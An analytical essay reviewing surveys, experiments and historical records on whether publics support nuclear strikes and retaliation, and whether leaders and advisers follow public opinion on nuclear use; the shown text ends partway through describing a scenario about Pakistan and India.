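Vivid detail can raise or lower support for a nuclear strike, so Koch and Wells's result does not show that informed people oppose strikes and uninformed people support them. The Iran story describes neither how the 20,000 soldiers die nor how Mashhad burns. A paragraph about a field hospital might raise support for the bomb as much as one about radiation sickness lowers it, so a fair test would include both. The result does show that some support depends on people not having thought about the bomb's effects, which would be hard to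 avoid in the news after a real strike.

### Which weapons people reject, and why

*What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* summarises an experiment in which nuclear weapons came last. Allison and colleagues, who wrote the summary, varied several features of an attack at once. In January 2023 they surveyed 1,046 American adults through Prolific, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. Respondents read that Japan, an American ally, was in conflict with China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and that the United States was considering a strike on a factory that built weapons for enemy warships.

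A computer chose the features of each strike at random. The factory was Chinese or Russian, the weapon was one of six types, the chance of success was 65 or 95 percent, and the attack would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. Respondents rated two such strikes on a five-point scale of approval and then picked one of them. They did this ten times, which produced more than 20,000 ratings. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers separate the effect of each feature from the effects of the others.

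| Change in the strike | Effect on approval (five-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Cyber weapon instead of conventional | +0.06 (could be chance) |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical weapon instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological weapon instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear weapon instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount of" deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |
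| 95 percent chance of success instead of 65 | +0.18 |

Allison and colleagues call casualties the strongest influence on support, and respondents agreed when asked. 71 percent said the number of deaths was very important to them, while 58 percent said the same about the weapon. But switching from a conventional to a nuclear weapon changed approval ratings more than switching from "some" deaths to "a massive amount". Because the design holds the stated deaths and odds constant, this is strong evidence that many Americans dislike nuclear weapons as such, and much stronger evidence than the comparison of two strikes in the 2015 Iran survey.

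The stated death toll also mattered less when the weapon was nuclear. Going from "some" deaths to "a massive amount" lowered approval of a conventional strike by about 0.7 points and of a nuclear one by about 0.3. Allison and colleagues suggest that respondents already expect a nuclear weapon to kill indiscriminately, so they learn little from a casualty figure. That would also help explain why approval of the strike on Iran barely moved between 100,000 and 2 million deaths. Some people may have reacted to the word "nuclear" and paid little attention to the number.

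Fear of a counterattack does not explain the ranking well. Respondents thought China about as likely to hit back after a conventional strike (87.1 percent) as after a chemical one (87.6 percent), though they liked the chemical strike far less. They also thought biological attacks more likely to escalate than nuclear ones. But Allison and colleagues did not ask how severe the counterattack would be. Someone who expected missiles after a conventional strike and the loss of San Francisco after a nuclear one could have rated the two counterattacks equally likely.

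Michal Smetana and colleagues reported in 2023 that Americans were more averse to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones. Allison and colleagues, whose own survey did not mention "rogue" states, suspect that chemical weapons made those respondents think of such states. The finding that nuclear weapons rank last is therefore less certain than the broad divide between nuclear and conventional arms.

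Respondents chose nuclear strikes only 32.7 percent of the time, which Allison and colleagues contrast with the much higher support in earlier surveys. But respondents had to pick one strike from every pair, even if they hated both, so the average strike was chosen half the time whatever people thought of it. The 32.7 percent shows that nuclear strikes usually lost to other strikes, but it doesn't measure how many Americans would back one.

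Another comparison is closer to the earlier experiments. Respondents choosing between a nuclear strike with a 95 percent chance of success and a non-nuclear strike with a 65 percent chance picked the non-nuclear strike 76 percent of the time. In the Syrian laboratory experiment, many people had accepted the nuclear weapon in return for better odds. Allison and colleagues point out that their respondents saw a wider range of alternatives and faced an enemy that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The stakes were also lower, since no American had died, the war was an ally's, and the target was a factory. The researchers concede that people might care more about success after an attack on American territory.

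### A rule that most endorse and an order that many would obey

In July and August 2024, Carpenter's research group, the Human Security Lab, asked directly about the rule. YouGov surveyed 1,500 Americans, some from the general public and some with military training (veterans and people on active duty). UMass Amherst reports that 83 percent of both groups said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a populated area. Both groups most often named environmental catastrophe and indiscriminate harm to civilians as the most important reasons never to use nuclear weapons. Those with military training were more likely to mention retaliation against Americans, while the general public was more concerned about mass starvation, fire and radiation.

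More than half of each group also wanted far stricter conditions for a launch than current policy sets. About a third of those people, or fewer than one in five respondents overall, wanted some authority besides the president to have a say.

The 83 percent comes from a general question that described no war, as does the 81 percent of Italians who called nuclear use always wrong. The same survey included a variant of the Iran story with a nuclear strike on a city. Carpenter (2025), in *US public opinion could tie Trump's hands in war with Iran*, writes that a majority of civilian and military respondents opposed the strike. A lack of sympathy for the troops is unlikely to explain this, since many of the respondents had served in the military themselves.

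The military-trained respondents also said what they would do if they received the order. About half would obey it and over a third would refuse. Another 15 percent chose to explain their answer, and most of them wrote that they would disobey, demand answers, desert or resign. Carpenter finds this heartening, but since 83 percent of these respondents think such a strike should never be legal and about half would help to carry it out, at least a third hold both views. They may believe that the law ought to forbid the attack but does not yet, or that a soldier must follow an order he thinks is wrong. Either way, support for the general principle is a weaker guide to behaviour than the 83 percent figure suggests.

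Only 21 percent of military-trained respondents said that nuclear weapons should never be used at all. So most of those who would ban strikes on populated areas object to killing the people there, not just to using the weapon. Their principle is closer to noncombatant immunity than to a nuclear taboo.

In June 2025, just before American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites, the lab repeated the question about obeying the order. The share who said they would obey was 5 points lower, even though tensions with Iran had risen and the Defense Department's leadership had changed. If the second sample was about as large as the first, the drop could easily be due to chance. Still, the result is evidence against a sharp rise in willingness to obey.

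### The real war with Iran

The bombing in June 2025 and the larger war that began on February 28, 2026 offer a limited check on answers about an imaginary war. Carpenter reviewed several polls taken after the 2025 attack and found little enthusiasm for it, although the aircraft had hit only military targets and the fighting was short. Only half of Trump's supporters told the Economist and YouGov that the strikes were a good idea. In another poll, support rose a little after people heard the reasons for the attack. Carpenter infers that Americans would be even less willing to tolerate large attacks on Iranian cities.

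AP and the NORC research centre polled 1,133 adults between February 19 and 23, during the tense negotiations that preceded the 2026 war. Only about three in ten had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in Trump's judgement on the use of nuclear weapons, and more than half trusted it only a little or not at all. The figures for military force in general were much the same. About six in ten Republicans had high trust in him, while roughly nine in ten Democrats had low trust. Yet 61 percent of all respondents called Iran an enemy, and 48 percent were extremely or very concerned that its nuclear programme threatened the United States directly.

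The poll took place five days before the war, when a third round of talks was about to start, so it cannot show how people reacted to the fighting. People who distrust a president's nuclear judgement in general may still support a particular strike when soldiers are dying.

The war also began very differently from the one in the survey. In the survey's fictional story, Iran attacks first, and the president considers bombing a city only after an invasion has stalled. In 2026 the United States and Israel attacked first, two days after the talks in Geneva were due to resume. Doubts about such a war are consistent with the North Korea survey, in which most Americans did not want to start one. But they are weak evidence of what the same people would accept after an attack like the one in the story.

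The poll on trust exposes one weakness in the story. Military chiefs whom respondents have no reason to doubt present the forecast of 20,000 American deaths as fact. In 2026 the forecast would have come through a government whose leader most Americans did not trust on this subject. Many of them might have asked whether the invasion would kill that many Americans, or why destroying a city was the only way to avoid invading.

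## Do voters want nuclear retaliation and the weapons for it?

The stories about Iran and the terrorist laboratories describe first use, but governments mostly justify their nuclear arsenals as a way to deter attacks by threatening retaliation. People who accept the bombing of Mashhad do not necessarily want an arsenal that can destroy enemy cities.

A respondent who approves of the strike on Mashhad does not necessarily want nuclear retaliation or the weapons for it. The respondent has accepted one use of a weapon that the United States already owns, against a country that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons, and may still think that the United States has too many warheads. People can want a retaliatory capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and strike back, because they think it deters enemies, while hoping that nobody ever fires the weapons. They would still have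 to choose between aiming at cities and aiming at military targets such as missile silos and naval bases, although some bases are so close to towns that striking them would also kill an enormous number of civilians.

### When the enemy fires first

Retaliation ought to be easier to support than first use. Tannenwald's taboo does not cover it, and a nuclear attack gives people far more to avenge than a damaged aircraft carrier does. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) quotes the political scientist Damon Coletta's prediction that in a nuclear crisis the public "will clamor for a decisive, wildly disproportionate response".

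In *Under the Umbrella*, Allison, Herzog and Ko (2022) tested whether people would support nuclear retaliation. They showed 6,623 Americans, Japanese and South Koreans realistic emergency alerts about a North Korean missile attack on an ally under the American "nuclear umbrella", the promise to defend certain countries with nuclear weapons if necessary. The researchers chose this crisis because it seemed one of the most likely to produce support for nuclear retaliation, so low support would be more informative than in a milder crisis.

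Support was low in all three countries. It rose when North Korea had used a nuclear weapon, but remained limited. Americans' demands for nuclear retaliation did not increase when the attack killed American troops based in the region, which surprised the researchers. Strategists call such troops a tripwire, because their deaths are supposed to make it politically impossible for the United States to stay out of the war.

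When Slovic and colleagues varied the number of American soldiers at risk in their 2024 rerun of the Iran story, support for a nuclear strike rose with that number. A strike on Iran would have saved those soldiers. In the Korean story the troops were already dead, and their deaths did not affect support. If most supporters of nuclear strikes wanted revenge, those deaths should have mattered too. The results fit better with a wish to protect soldiers who are still alive. Fear may also have played a part, since North Korea could fire again and Iran had no nuclear weapons.

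Lauren Sukin, a political scientist at Oxford, found in an experiment published in 2020 that Americans and South Koreans were less willing to support a nuclear strike when the adversary had signalled nuclear restraint, according to a summary by Smetana and colleagues. Few supported first use against Russia or North Korea in any case. One explanation is that people want nuclear weapons used mainly to stop an attack they expect, and a signal of restraint makes the attack seem less likely. Another is that an enemy who shows restraint seems to deserve less punishment. The two explanations would lead to different policies in a war, because reassurance could calm people who are afraid but would do little for those who are angry about an attack that has already happened.

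### Polls that find majorities for retaliation

Ordinary polls show a much more warlike public. In March 2024, YouGov asked 2,217 American adults about nuclear use in general terms. Only 17 percent supported an American first strike. If the United States were attacked with nuclear weapons first, 62 percent would support a nuclear response, 19 percent would oppose it, and about a fifth were undecided.

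Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog (2026), in *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, report similar majorities from a June 2023 survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries. The researchers asked whether people would approve of the United States using nuclear weapons in response to an attack on one of its allies. They asked most Europeans about a Russian attack on a NATO country other than their own, Australians about a Chinese attack on Taiwan, and Egyptians about an Iranian attack on Saudi Arabia. If the attack was nuclear, a majority approved of American nuclear retaliation in every country where they asked the question (they did not ask it in China). If the attack was conventional, 53 percent of the whole sample still approved, even though the United States would then be the first to use nuclear weapons.

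In three countries, the question was about an attack on the respondents' own country. The table shows the percentage who approved of the United States responding with nuclear weapons.

| Country attacked | After a conventional attack | After a nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|
| India | 43 | 54 |
| Indonesia | 54 | 76 |
| Japan | 59 | 77 |

The Japanese figure is hard to reconcile with the low support that Allison and colleagues found in Japan, and with other answers in the same survey. In that survey, 57 percent of Japanese respondents strongly disagreed that using nuclear weapons can be morally justified. At least a third of them must therefore have rejected nuclear use on moral grounds and approved of it in defence of Japan. Some may see retaliation as a wrong that a government sometimes has to commit. Others may have been thinking of Hiroshima when they answered the moral question and of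 North Korea when they answered the question about defending Japan.

Support for first use was lower in response to general questions than to vivid stories. Italians called nuclear use always wrong, while near-majorities elsewhere backed a strike on a laboratory in Libya. Support for retaliation, however, is higher in response to general questions. The effect of a vivid story therefore depends on what it adds, and is not simply to bring out warlike feelings that a poll misses. The Iran story adds 20,000 soldiers who can be saved. An emergency alert about North Korean missiles adds an enemy who may have more of them, and reminds people of what a nuclear exchange would be like to live through. A general question about retaliation includes none of these details, only that the other side started it.

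The polls also differ in which country is under attack, and Americans are much more willing to retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States than for one on another country. *Americans Hesitant to Use Nuclear Weapons to Defend Allies*, a Chicago Council on Global Affairs report on a survey about defending allies against Russia, found that about four in ten Republicans, four in ten Democrats and three in ten independents supported nuclear use. Another 32 percent of Republicans would use nuclear weapons to defend the United States but not those allies. Among supporters, Democrats and independents were more likely than Republicans to support nuclear use only if Russia had used nuclear weapons first.

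An American president who retaliated after a nuclear attack on an American city could probably count on majority approval. The evidence that the public would demand retaliation is much weaker. The 62 percent told YouGov they would support a response, but nobody asked whether they would punish a president who chose a conventional one. The officials whom Smetana and colleagues surveyed also responded less to public opinion about retaliation than to opinion about first use.

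### What the missiles would hit

Neither YouGov nor the 24-country survey named a target. A respondent who approved of "nuclear weapons in response" could have pictured a submarine base, a missile field or Moscow, so these answers cannot show that the public wants an arsenal aimed at cities.

The evidence that does mention civilians is mixed. Many Americans chose to bomb Mashhad in a hypothetical scenario, but there the United States would have been the first to use nuclear weapons. In a 2024 UMass Amherst survey, 83 percent of respondents said a nuclear strike on a populated area should never be legal, and the question made no exception for retaliation.

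In 2025 the same research group asked Americans who wanted limits on nuclear use which limits they would favour. People could choose more than one. UMass Amherst reports these shares:

| Limit on nuclear use | Support among those who wanted limits (percent) |
|---|---|
| Only in retaliation for a nuclear strike on Americans | 62 |
| Only if someone besides the president also authorises it | 44 |
| Only if the targets are strictly military | 33 |
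| Only if civilians and the environment suffer no radiological effects | 29 |
| Only against other nuclear-armed states | 27 |

Many more people ticked a limit on firing first than one on what the weapon hits. That could mean that most of them would accept a retaliatory strike on a city. They may also have assumed that a lawful strike would be aimed at military targets anyway, or ticked only the limit that mattered most to them. The first row shows support for restricting nuclear use to retaliation, which doesn't amount to a call for retaliation. Someone who wants that restriction may still hope for a non-nuclear response to a nuclear attack.

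To find out whether people want cities hit, researchers would have to describe the same enemy attack to everyone and vary the reply, for example a strike on an isolated missile field for one group and a strike on a city for another. In their experiment, Sukin and Seitz, both at Oxford, instead varied the target of an attack on the United States (conventional bases, nuclear facilities or civilian facilities) and whether the weapons used were conventional or nuclear. They then measured whether Americans wanted to retaliate or make concessions, how severe the retaliation should be, and what respondents felt. Their announcement describes the design but not the results. If an attack on civilians produces much more demand for a nuclear reply than an attack on bases, that will suggest that people want the reply to match the offence, but it won't show whether they want the reply to harm civilians.

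### Wanting the bomb and wanting to ban it

In the 24-country survey, Sukin and colleagues also asked whether people would approve if their government decided to build nuclear weapons, or to build more if it already had some. The table shows the answers, in percentages, beside the share who strongly disagreed that using nuclear weapons can be morally justified.

| Country | Would approve of building nuclear weapons | Strongly reject nuclear use as immoral |
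|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 85 | 37 |
| Saudi Arabia | 79 | 31 |
| India (more weapons) | 75 | 25 |
| South Korea | 69 | 50 |
| Turkey | 66 | 53 |
| Indonesia | 62 | 26 |
| Taiwan | 60 | 35 |
| Nigeria | 56 | 27 |
| Mexico | 41 | 61 |
| France (more weapons) | 39 | 36 |
| South Africa | 38 | 41 |
| Britain (more weapons) | 36 | 44 |
| United States (more weapons) | 34 | 38 |

In South Korea and Turkey, at least 19 percent of respondents must have wanted their country to build nuclear weapons while strongly denying that anyone could be justified in using them. This combination makes sense if they wanted the weapons to deter an enemy, but is hard to explain if they wanted to use them.

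A strong majority in every country also supported the treaty banning nuclear weapons, including about three-quarters of people in countries with an American nuclear guarantee. Sukin and colleagues combined answers to several questions into two scores, one for deterrence and one for disarmament, and found that most people in every country held some views in favor of each. The pattern was about as strong among veterans, people with graduate degrees and those who work on policy, so ignorance probably doesn't explain it. The researchers suggest that people may want disarmament for others and deterrence for themselves, just as voters want better public services paid for by somebody else's taxes. People may also prefer a world without nuclear weapons but want their own country protected until then.

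Much of this overlap involves no contradiction. One of the disarmament questions was whether the United States should reduce its arsenal. A Saudi who wants Saudi Arabia to have nuclear weapons and the United States to have fewer scores on both scales. So does an American who would retaliate after a nuclear attack but thinks a few hundred warheads would be enough. The treaty question described the treaty as seeking to ban all nuclear weapons "worldwide". It omitted that Britain would have to give up its weapons if it joined, even if Russia kept its own. Support for a worldwide ban is little evidence that people would support joining on those terms.

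Americans are also lukewarm about their nuclear arsenal in other polls. In a YouGov survey from late October and early November 2025, 49 percent were very or somewhat concerned about their country having nuclear weapons. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Generational Attitudes in a New Nuclear Age* reports that younger Americans are less confident than older ones that the weapons help prevent conflict. Perhaps the people who say they would support nuclear retaliation are mostly accepting an arsenal they have always lived with.

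### The South Korean demand for a bomb

Public demand for nuclear weapons currently matters most in South Korea, because the country has the industry to build them and a nuclear-armed enemy on its border. The 69 percent approval in June 2023 is typical of recent polls. The Korea Economic Institute of America (2026) gives 68 percent from a survey that began around August 2025, and its *America's Nuclear Red Line* mentions several polls above 70 percent. The 2023 question asked whether people would approve if the government decided to build nuclear weapons, while the 2025 figure is for support "if North Korean nuclearization continues". That condition makes it easier to agree, but it hardly matters in practice because few people expect North Korea to stop.

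Roughly 72 percent of South Koreans in the 2025 survey thought a conflict was imminent. Many also doubt that the United States would risk its own cities for Seoul. Yet when Allison and colleagues presented South Koreans with a scenario in which North Korea attacked, few wanted the United States to respond with nuclear weapons. Together, the surveys suggest that the South Korean public would feel safer with a bomb but is reluctant to see one used. Because the surveys used different samples in different years, they can't show how many individuals hold both views.

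South Korean arguments about deterrence support the same reading. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) describes South Koreans who want the United States to declare that it would answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. They worry that if Washington leaves room for a conventional response, Kim Jong Un could doubt American resolve and risk an attack. They want a nuclear threat that Kim believes because they think it would keep him from ever attacking.

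People in some allied countries also fear American nuclear weapons even as they rely on them. In *East Asia's Alliance Dilemma*, Sukin and Seo (2024) surveyed people in Australia, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in June 2023. They found signs of worry both that the United States would abandon its friends in a crisis and that it would drag them into a nuclear war. Interest in building their own nuclear weapons was mixed. Such weapons could appeal to people with either worry, because their own government would decide when to use them.

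If South Koreans mainly want reassurance, better American guarantees should reduce their demand for a bomb. The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, argues that they would. Several European allies host American nuclear weapons but South Korea does not, and the institute suggests that if it did, South Koreans might be as uninterested as Europeans in a bomb of their own. It attributes the wish for stronger nuclear assurances in both South Korea and Poland to a serious threat combined with a lack of concrete measures.

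The 24-country survey gives this argument mixed support. Belgium hosts American nuclear weapons, and only 37 percent of Belgians would approve of building their own, compared with 48 percent of Poles, who live closer to Russia and host none. But Turkey also hosts American weapons, and 66 percent of Turks would approve of a Turkish bomb. Turks may distrust the United States or want the bomb for national prestige, and a guarantee would change neither.

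European governments have also been discussing whether French and perhaps British nuclear weapons could protect the rest of the continent. In March 2025, President Macron offered to open a debate on extending French protection to allies. The Polish and Belgian figures are weak evidence of how voters see that idea, because they concern national weapons. A Pole who opposes a Polish bomb could still welcome French protection. The 39 percent of French people who would approve of a larger arsenal were not told that it might be meant to protect Poland.

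### A British leader who would not fire

Voters seldom learn in advance whether a leader would refuse to use nuclear weapons, but in Britain they did. Britain's entire nuclear force consists of Trident missiles on four submarines, at least one of which is always at sea. On September 30, 2015, less than three weeks after becoming Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn told the BBC he would not use the weapons if he became prime minister. His defence spokeswoman, Maria Eagle, called the remark unhelpful.

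On July 18, 2016, Theresa May, who had been prime minister for five days, asked Parliament to approve a new generation of submarines. George Kerevan, a Scottish National Party MP, asked whether she was personally prepared to authorise a strike that could kill 100,000 innocent men, women and children. May said "Yes" and added that the whole point of a deterrent was that enemies needed to know Britain would be prepared to use it. The House of Commons approved the submarines by 472 votes to 117, and most Labour MPs voted in favour.

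Kerevan asked about 100,000 deaths, the same number as in the smaller strike on Mashhad, but he did not describe a war, and May did not say whether she meant first use or retaliation. She answered yes because of the effect her answer would have on enemies. She did not claim that killing that many people would be right, or that voters wanted her to do it.

Other party leaders have since also said they would be willing to use nuclear weapons. Jo Swinson, the Liberal Democrat leader, simply answered yes when asked on television in November 2019. Liz Truss told a Conservative audience in August 2022 that she was ready to give the order, and the audience applauded. Keir Starmer, Corbyn's successor, said in June 2024, a month before he won a general election, that Britain had to be prepared to use its deterrent. His saying so during a campaign suggests he thought Corbyn's answer had lost votes,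 or might lose them.

The election results do not settle whether Jeremy Corbyn's refusal to commit to nuclear retaliation cost Labour votes. When a BBC studio audience pressed him on nuclear weapons in June 2017, he ruled out first use and would not say whether he would retaliate. A few days later, Labour won 40 percent of the vote, up from 30 percent in 2015. In December 2019, with the same leader and the same known views, it fell to 32 percent and won its fewest seats since 1935. Jo Swinson, the Liberal Democrat leader, who had said she would be prepared to use nuclear weapons, lost her seat in the same election. Brexit, the economy and opinions of Corbyn himself could easily have hidden a loss of a few points over nuclear weapons in either election. But the results make it unlikely that refusing to commit to retaliation always ruins a party's chances.

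Labour also complicated the test, because its 2017 and 2019 manifestos supported renewing Trident. People who voted Labour could therefore support keeping the submarines while choosing a prime minister who did not intend to fire their missiles. Critics found this absurd because a deterrent that everyone knows will not be used deters nobody. The criticism has some merit, but an enemy could not be sure that Corbyn would keep his word after an attack on London, or that he would still be in office.

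Because of this problem, a poll showing that Corbyn's statement was unpopular would not prove that voters wanted him to destroy a city. People who want Trident only as a threat have good reason to object to a leader who announces that the threat is empty. They could object just as strongly as people who do want retaliation, and the two groups would give the same answer to a question about whether his statement made them less likely to vote Labour. (An AI system known to refuse such strikes would meet the same objection.)

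British answers in the June 2023 survey fit the idea that many people want to threaten nuclear retaliation more than they want to carry it out. Only 36 percent wanted Britain to build more nuclear weapons, 44 percent strongly denied that using them could be moral, and a strong majority supported the treaty to ban them. But a majority approved of American nuclear retaliation for a Russian nuclear attack on a NATO ally. The 36 percent does not measure support for having a deterrent, because none of these questions was about keeping Trident at its present size, and someone content with its four submarines would have answered no to building more weapons.

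A poll could separate the two groups by asking what should happen once deterrence has failed. British prime ministers face that question on taking office, when they write to the commander of every Trident submarine with instructions in case an enemy has destroyed the British government. The letters stay sealed, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. By the time a commander opened one, millions of Britons could be dead and there would be no attack left to deter. A prime minister can tell Parliament that they would retaliate and secretly instruct the commanders not to. Voters who wanted only the threat would have no reason to mind, as long as the instructions stayed secret.

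## Do leaders follow the public on nuclear use?

British voters never learn what a prime minister has written in those letters, so voters can affect the decision only if the prime minister already cares what they would want. Other governments also keep their nuclear plans secret, and scholars disagree about how much public opinion influences those plans.

Tannenwald found, as Smetana and colleagues summarise her work, that American leaders acutely felt the public opposition that emerged after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She counts this opposition among the main reasons they did not use nuclear weapons against North Korea, China or North Vietnam. Early writers on foreign policy, such as Walter Lippmann and Gabriel Almond, by contrast, thought public opinion was too unstructured to have much effect on what governments did. Later researchers found cases in which voters did change foreign policy,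 but nuclear use could still be an exception, since a president can order a strike after consulting only a handful of people.

### What officials expected of the public in 1948

American officials worried about public opinion early on, though not always because they expected it to restrain them. In September 1948 the staff of the National Security Council, which brings together the president's senior security advisers, drafted NSC 30, a paper on whether the United States should decide in advance to use atomic weapons in a war. It called public opinion "a factor of considerable importance". According to Butterworth, in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Far Eastern Affairs*, the paper recommended preparing fully to use the weapons but not yet seeking a decision. One reason, according to a document in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation, was that the staff thought the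 risk of public controversy, and of speculation abroad, outweighed the benefits of deciding.

Allen (1948) warned in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs* that public opinion "might force the use of atomic weapons" on a president who opposed it, because Americans would refuse to accept casualties that a shorter war could avoid. According to CrimeReads, Truman, who was then president, repeatedly said that he had ordered the use of the bomb once and did not want to do it again, "ever".

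Allen's memo predicted that the public would demand the bomb and the president would hold back. In Tannenwald's history, the public restrains its leaders. The Korean War soon tested Allen's prediction, and in 1950 most Americans told Gallup they did not want the bomb used there.

### Eisenhower, Dulles and Korea

Eisenhower, Truman's successor, was much more willing to consider using nuclear weapons. The minutes of the National Security Council (1953) for February 11 describe a discussion of Kaesong, an area of about 28 square miles that American forces had agreed not to attack during armistice talks. Communist troops had since filled it. Eisenhower suggested considering tactical (battlefield) atomic weapons and called the area a good target for them. Dulles complained that the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, and wanted to "break down this false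 distinction". Eisenhower added that if America's allies objected, he might ask them for three or more extra divisions instead.

The president returned to the subject on March 31. According to the National Security Council (1953) record, he admitted that Korea had few good tactical targets but thought using atomic weapons would be worthwhile if it brought a substantial victory. One of the civilian consultants at the meeting, speaking for the group, said that Americans would welcome an armistice but would support an all-out effort if the talks failed. Another urged the use of "a couple of atomic weapons". Eisenhower answered that perhaps the United States should use them, but that the effect on its allies would be very serious because they expected to be the battleground in an atomic war with the Soviet Union. Dulles conceded that the country could not use the bomb given world opinion at the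 time. He and Eisenhower agreed that the "tabu" surrounding atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed.

The fighting ended with an armistice in July, without a nuclear attack. After a conference in Bermuda that December, Dulles told the National Security Council that Britain and France were still stubbornly resisting any automatic use of atomic weapons, even if the Communists restarted the war.

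These records support Tannenwald's claim that opinion restrained leaders, and they are strong evidence because Eisenhower and Dulles wanted to be free of that restraint. But the obstacle they cited was foreign opinion, and the consultants told them that Americans would support a bigger war. The records also partly support sceptics, since the two men wanted to change opinion rather than obey it. The minutes cannot show how much opinion mattered compared with the shortage of good targets and the prospect of an armistice.

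### A poll in a classified memo

An experiment can test how a more warlike public might affect decisions about nuclear use, which historians cannot do for 1953. Between October 2024 and January 2025, Smetana and colleagues surveyed 103 sitting members of the British Parliament and 420 American and 406 British government employees. The employees worked on policy and took part through Prolific. Participants imagined being the national security adviser to their own president or prime minister and read fictional classified memos about three crises.

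In the first crisis, the leader has publicly warned Iran that any use of chemical weapons will bring a devastating nuclear response. Iran fires nerve agents at American or British bases in the Middle East anyway, killing at least 4,700 troops and 6,100 local civilians. The military proposes striking key military sites in Iran with either nuclear or conventional missiles. Nuclear missiles would have a high chance of destroying the chemical weapons but would cause significant collateral damage, while conventional missiles would have a moderate chance and cause less damage. The government is divided over which to use.

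The memo also described a poll taken before the attack. Some participants read that 81 percent of the public supported a nuclear response to chemical weapons, and others that 81 percent opposed one. A third of the government employees saw no poll, and their answers generally fell between those of the other two groups. Participants then said how likely they were to advise a nuclear strike and how likely they thought their leader was to prefer one. The table shows the percentage who answered "likely".

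| Group | Would advise a strike: public opposed | Would advise a strike: public in favour | Expected leader to prefer one: public opposed | Expected leader to prefer one: public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American employees | 34 | 57 | 48 | 67 |
| British employees | 26 | 42 | 37 | 59 |
| British parliamentarians | 19 | 35 | 23 | 36 |

Public support increased the share who would advise a strike by 23 percentage points among the Americans and 16 points in both British groups. The effects on the employees are far too large to be due to chance. The effect on parliamentarians just missed statistical significance, probably because the sample was small, since it matches the effect on the British employees. There is little evidence that the poll changed what parliamentarians expected the prime minister to do. Smetana and colleagues suggest that parliamentarians may trust governments to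 follow established strategy rather than passing opinion.

The effects of public support are about as large as those in similar experiments on conventional force, which Smetana and colleagues cite for comparison. Public support raised approval by 16 points among Israeli parliamentarians considering strikes on Lebanon, 19 points among British parliamentarians considering patrols in the South China Sea, and 15 points among American officers considering operations in Somalia. So officials do not seem to disregard public opinion just because the weapon is nuclear.

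But public opinion did not fully determine what the American employees would advise. A third would still have advised a nuclear strike that four-fifths of the public opposed, and over two-fifths did not say they were likely to advise one even when four-fifths supported it.

Participants were also more likely to think their leader would prefer a nuclear strike than to advise one themselves. When the public was opposed, 34 percent of American employees would have advised a strike and 48 percent thought the president would prefer one. Smetana and colleagues point out that officials who think public opinion will sway others may build a coalition to prevent a strike. They might also keep quiet if they think the president has already decided.

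### How much a real poll would move a president

The experiment compared 81 percent public support with 81 percent opposition, a difference of about 62 points in support. Real polls on nuclear strikes are rarely so lopsided. Approval was between 50 and 60 percent in the 2015 Iran survey and the North Korea survey. If the effect on advisers were proportional to the change in public support, a ten-point rise would win over only about three or four advisers in every hundred. But officials may care mainly about which side has the majority, in which case a narrow majority could count for almost as much as a large one. The experiment did not include a narrow majority.

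The poll was also unusually relevant because it asked about the same attack that then took place, and the leader had already publicly threatened a nuclear response. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the damage leaders suffer at home when they back down from a threat. Smetana and colleagues chose a crisis with a public threat partly because they expected opinion to matter more there, and they assume it would matter much less if the threat were vague or private. A president would also hear from generals, allies and members of Congress, whose advice could outweigh a poll.

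Advisers also differ from presidents. A government employee answering an online survey won't lose an election over the answer or have to live with having killed thousands of people. A president faces both, and the two could favor opposite decisions. Advice still matters, and officials have long planned for it. The National Security Council's *Staff Study Prepared by Representatives of the Special Committee* (1952) set out to find the most effective way for a president to obtain advice on using atomic weapons. But a president can reject that advice. The experiment is good evidence that public opinion can affect the advice a president receives, but weaker evidence about what the president then orders.

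### Retaliation against North Korea

In the second crisis, North Korea ignores a similar warning and fires two nuclear missiles, one at an American or British aircraft carrier group and one at the South Korean port of Busan. The missiles kill 4,100 of the participant's compatriots, 4,000 South Korean troops and 34,500 South Korean civilians. The leader must again choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on military sites, this time to destroy North Korea's nuclear weapons. The poll shows 83 percent of the public either in favor of a nuclear response or against it.

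Public support for a nuclear strike raised the share who would advise one by only 9 to 11 percentage points. It raised the share who expected their leader to prefer a strike by 6 points among American employees and 8 points among British employees. Parliamentarians were slightly less likely to expect their leader to prefer a strike when the public supported it.

The effect was statistically significant only among the British employees. The article's results section misprints this group as "U. government employees", but its introduction and discussion both identify the British employees, as does Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?*. Willingness to advise a strike rose by about the same amount among British and American employees, so the difference in significance does not show that only British officials listen to the public about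 retaliation.

Smetana and colleagues suggest that public opinion matters less once an enemy has broken the nuclear taboo. Officials may feel that a nuclear attack demands a response in kind, or they may be focused on destroying North Korea's remaining weapons before it can fire them. The experiment cannot separate these reasons because the North Korean and Iranian stories differ both in who used nuclear weapons first and in whether the enemy has any left. Adding a story in which a nuclear-armed enemy attacks with conventional weapons would help separate them.

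The difference between the two crises is uncertain. In the British groups the effect fell from 16 points to about 10, which could easily be chance with so few people. The American drop, from 23 points to 11 or less, is better evidence of a difference.

Officials were more willing to advise a nuclear strike on North Korea than on Iran. Most Americans also tell pollsters they would support a nuclear response to a nuclear attack, so a president responding to one might face little conflict between advisers and voters. Advisers and voters are more likely to disagree about first use, where the poll had its clearest effect.

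### Threats by other countries

The third crisis tested whether officials think public opinion matters in another country. In the scenario, Pakistan drops four tactical nuclear bombs on Indian barracks in Kashmir, although India's prime minister has threatened nuclear retaliation. Some participants read that 82 percent of Indians supported carrying out the threat, and others read that 82 percent opposed it. They then estimated how likely the prime minister was to prefer carrying it out.

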